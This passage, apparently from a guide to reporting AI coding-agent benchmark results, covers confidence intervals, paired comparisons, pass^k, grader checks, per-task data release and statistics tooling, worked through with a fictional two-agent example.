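| Number of tasks and clusters | Treating 500 tasks from twelve repositories as 500 independent ones | Miller |
| Attempts per task | Taking one lucky run for a stable average | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Interval for each score, and what it covers | Taking a margin for repeated runs as a margin for the underlying skill | Miller; NIST for the coverage |
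| Paired difference with its interval | Comparing agents by whether their intervals overlap | Miller |
| pass@k and pass^k | Assuming that a good average means steady success | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Rule for selecting the version, and number tried | Taking the luckiest of ten versions for a typical one | International Network, in part |
| Scaffold, grader and environment versions | Crediting the model with an effect of the software | Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi |
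| Memory, processor, time and step limits | Taking a crash or a cut-off for a lack of ability | Anthropic, for memory and processors |
| Share of attempts graded | Counting ungraded work as failure without knowing it | Liu; Masters and colleagues |
| Exact model identifier and run dates | Assuming that a proprietary model stayed the same | Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi |
| Reasoning effort and sampling settings | Comparing one model at full effort with another at low effort | Reuel and colleagues |
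| Tokens and cost | Overlooking that one agent spent a hundred times as much | Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi |
| Who ran each model | Treating a rival's copied score as part of the same experiment | Reuel and colleagues |

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the environment's digest, a fingerprint calculated from the container's contents. A version tag is not enough because its owner can later attach it to different software.

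### A filled-in example

Suppose an evaluator compares two fictional coding agents by running both on 200 tasks, each from a different software project, with five attempts per task.

| | Agent A (open-weight) | Agent B (proprietary) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (standard error) | 58.6% (2.8) | 53.2% (2.8) | +5.4 (2.8) |
| 95% interval, tasks of this kind | 53.1 to 64.1 | 47.7 to 58.7 | −0.1 to +10.9 |
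| 95% interval, these 200 tasks | 56.6 to 60.6 | 51.1 to 55.3 | +2.5 to +8.3 |
| pass@5 | 79.0% | 75.0% | +4.0 |
| pass^5 | 35.0% | 29.0% | +6.0 |
| Attempts graded | 1,000 of 1,000 | 994 of 1,000; rest count as failures | |
| Model identifier | A-70B, weights revision 3 | B-2026-10-14 | |
| Run dates | 2–9 November 2026 | 2–9 November 2026 | |
| Version selection | Last checkpoint; rule fixed before testing | Default version; no tuning | |
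| Scaffold and grader | Scaffold 2.3, grader 1.4 | Scaffold 2.3, grader 1.4 | |
| Limits per attempt | 16 GB memory, 4 processors, 2 hours | 16 GB memory, 4 processors, 2 hours | |
| Reasoning effort | Highest | Highest | |
| Cost per attempt | $0.90 | $2.40 | |

The two agents' average results on each task have a correlation of 0.50. A would very probably still lead in a rerun of these 200 tasks, but the interval for its lead on tasks of this kind in general just includes zero. NIST also found pairs of real models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

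The line about grading lets a reader check how much the missing grades could matter. If all six of B's ungraded attempts were successes, B's score would be 53.8% and A's lead would shrink to 4.8 points.

### Four common claims

#### "A beats B"

The claim "A beats B" needs a paired interval for the difference in success rates that excludes zero. Both agents must have run under the same conditions, and neither can have been selected using the test tasks. If the evaluator chose the pair after seeing a whole ranking, the interval also needs a correction for multiple comparisons. Even then, a result on 200 tasks supports "A beats B on these 200 tasks", but not "A is better than B at fixing software".

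A fair wording would be: "A scored 5.4 points higher than B on these 200 tasks. On similar tasks, A's lead could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 11 points." *FlyAOC* describes its close results as "point-estimate patterns", which is accurate, but readers without statistical training will understand "A scored higher in this sample" more easily.

#### "A matches B"

This claim needs an equivalence test with a margin that the evaluator set in advance. With a margin of 5 points, the example fails the test because the 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 10.0. The same data support a narrower claim that may be all a buyer needs: "On tasks of this kind, A is less than 5 points worse than B." If the data don't support the narrower claim either, the evaluator can write that the test was too small to tell whether the agents perform equally well.

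#### "A is state of the art"

Miller says the usual practice is to print the highest number in bold without necessarily testing whether it is significantly higher. A claim that a model is the best needs a comparison with every serious rival under the same conditions, corrected for the number of comparisons. It also needs a date, because a new release can make it false within weeks.

When the evidence isn't strong enough to identify a single best agent, the report can name the group of top agents whose scores are too close to separate. For example, it could include the sentence "A had the highest score of the nine agents tested in November 2026, but its lead over the next four was within sampling error." A buyer can use this to choose the cheapest of the five.

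#### "A is reliable"

A single run can't show that an agent is reliable, because it doesn't reveal whether the agent always fails the same tasks or different ones each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that a developer can work around a fixed set of failures but not around failures that change from run to run. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in their tests of 14 models.

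They also argue that repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one part of reliability, consistency. The other parts are robustness to changes such as a reworded request, predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much damage its failures do). An agent that completes a refund in every repeated test may still fail when the customer words the request differently.

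In the example, A solves 58.6% of tasks on average but only 35% in all five attempts, so the report should give those two numbers and avoid the word "reliable". Even for a consistent agent, "solved 90% of the tasks in all five attempts" is better than "reliable" because it gives the number of attempts. Whether 90% is enough depends on the use. Princeton researchers note that 90% accuracy may be adequate when a person supervises the agent but not when it works alone.

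### When pass^k should stand beside pass@1

If each task has already been attempted several times, calculating pass^k requires no further runs, and Bjarnason and colleagues recommend always reporting it. It matters most when failures reach users directly. If a person reviews every result, pass@1 gives a good idea of how much work that person will have to redo.

A report should state $k$, because pass^k falls as $k$ grows and two agents can be compared only at the same $k$. It should also give an interval. For example, A's pass^5 of 35% has a margin of error of about 6.6 points for tasks of this kind.

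Grading errors affect pass^k more than pass@1. If a grader randomly rejects 2% of correct attempts, an agent that never fails will have a pass@1 of 98% but a pass^5 of about 90%. An evaluator should therefore check the grader before blaming a low pass^k on the agent.

### Release the result of every task

Readers can answer many questions about a score if the evaluator publishes a file with one row per attempt. Each row needs to show the task, agent, attempt number, result and whether the attempt finished normally.

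Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, had to compare models without such a file. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives only total scores for nine models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions, so the tests had to be unpaired. Chandrahas tested all 36 pairs and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction. Chandrahas notes that a paired analysis could probably separate more models. By Wang's rule, it would reduce the standard errors by about 30%, enough to make all three gaps significant.

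Full records of what each agent did are more useful still, because other people can regrade them. Masters and colleagues regraded saved outputs and found that changing only the scoring rule moved scores by up to 20.9 points. On τ-bench, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped ranks under different graders. On MLE-bench, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. Researchers can also check old records for things the original grading did not cover. In one set of safety tests, 20.6% of the responses that had passed as safe came with forbidden tool calls.

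Full records can reveal tasks that should stay secret. An evaluator can still publish the pass-or-fail results under neutral task numbers. If each task keeps the same number across evaluations, outsiders can make paired comparisons without seeing the tasks.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of repeated runs is a real problem for academic groups like their own, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run. Whether they do depends on the decision. In the example, one run of both agents costs $660 and five runs cost $3,300. The extra $2,640 reduces the standard error of A's lead from 4.1 points to 2.8. That is a small expense for a company choosing a supplier, but perhaps not for a student comparing two prompts.

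Most items on the reporting list need only one run, including an interval for the success rate on tasks of this kind, a paired difference and a description of the full set-up. If repeating the whole benchmark isn't feasible, repeating a small subset of tasks still gives a rough estimate of run-to-run variation.

Another correct objection is that a single error bar beside each score can't be right for every comparison, because the standard error of the gap depends on the correlation between the two agents' results. In the example, each agent's score has a standard error of 2.8 points. The standard error of the gap is 1.8 points with a correlation of 0.8, 2.8 with a correlation of 0.5, and 3.5 with a correlation of 0.2.

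The bar is still useful for judging A's score alone, as long as it is clearly labeled for that purpose. For comparisons, Miller's second table lists each model's difference from a baseline. On a leaderboard, the baseline could be the current leader or the model that most readers already use. Readers can compare the remaining pairs using task-level results.

A significance threshold can also turn a continuous measure of evidence into a yes or no. A's lead over B has a p-value of 0.054, so it is not significant at the 0.05 level. Two more successes among A's 1,000 attempts would have brought the p-value below 0.05, though the evidence would have been almost the same. An interval makes the strength of the evidence easier to see, since "−0.1 to +10.9" looks different from "−5 to +5" even though both include zero.

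Thresholds are still worth keeping, because a developer who can call any lead "suggestive" after seeing the results will tend to do so for its own model. A threshold fixed in advance limits that freedom, and an interval printed next to the verdict shows how close the result was to the threshold.

### Software and official guidance

Chandrahas's evalci is a free Python library that does most of these calculations from a table with one row per result. It calculates Wilson intervals, paired tests, corrections for multiple comparisons and sample sizes, and reads the output of two common evaluation programs. For two agents with several attempts per task, the evaluator should first average the attempts at each task:

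```python
import evalci
# a_scores, b_scores: average result on each task, in the same task order
result = evalci.compare(a_scores, b_scores, method="permutation")
evalci.report(result)   # difference, 95% interval, p-value, number of tasks
```

The permutation test randomly flips the sign of each task's difference many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. The bootstrap interval tends to be too narrow when there are few tasks. For single attempts, evalci's version of McNemar's test is more conservative than the mid-p version. The library can't detect whether the two sets of results came from comparable runs.

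Official guidance supports much of the reporting list, but little of that guidance is specific to agents. In January 2026, NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, for comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as covering both language models and agents. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, consider releasing results for individual test items, and qualify their claims. The draft treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. The International Network's document covers statistical power and the trade-off between cost and the number of trials, but leaves the interpretation of results and the special problems of agents to other publications.

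The Canadian government department ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%. It suggests there may be no statistical reason to prefer this model or one that scores 87, because their intervals overlap. That conclusion is right here, because a lead of four questions can't be significant when each model is run once, but a paired interval is generally a better method than checking for overlap.
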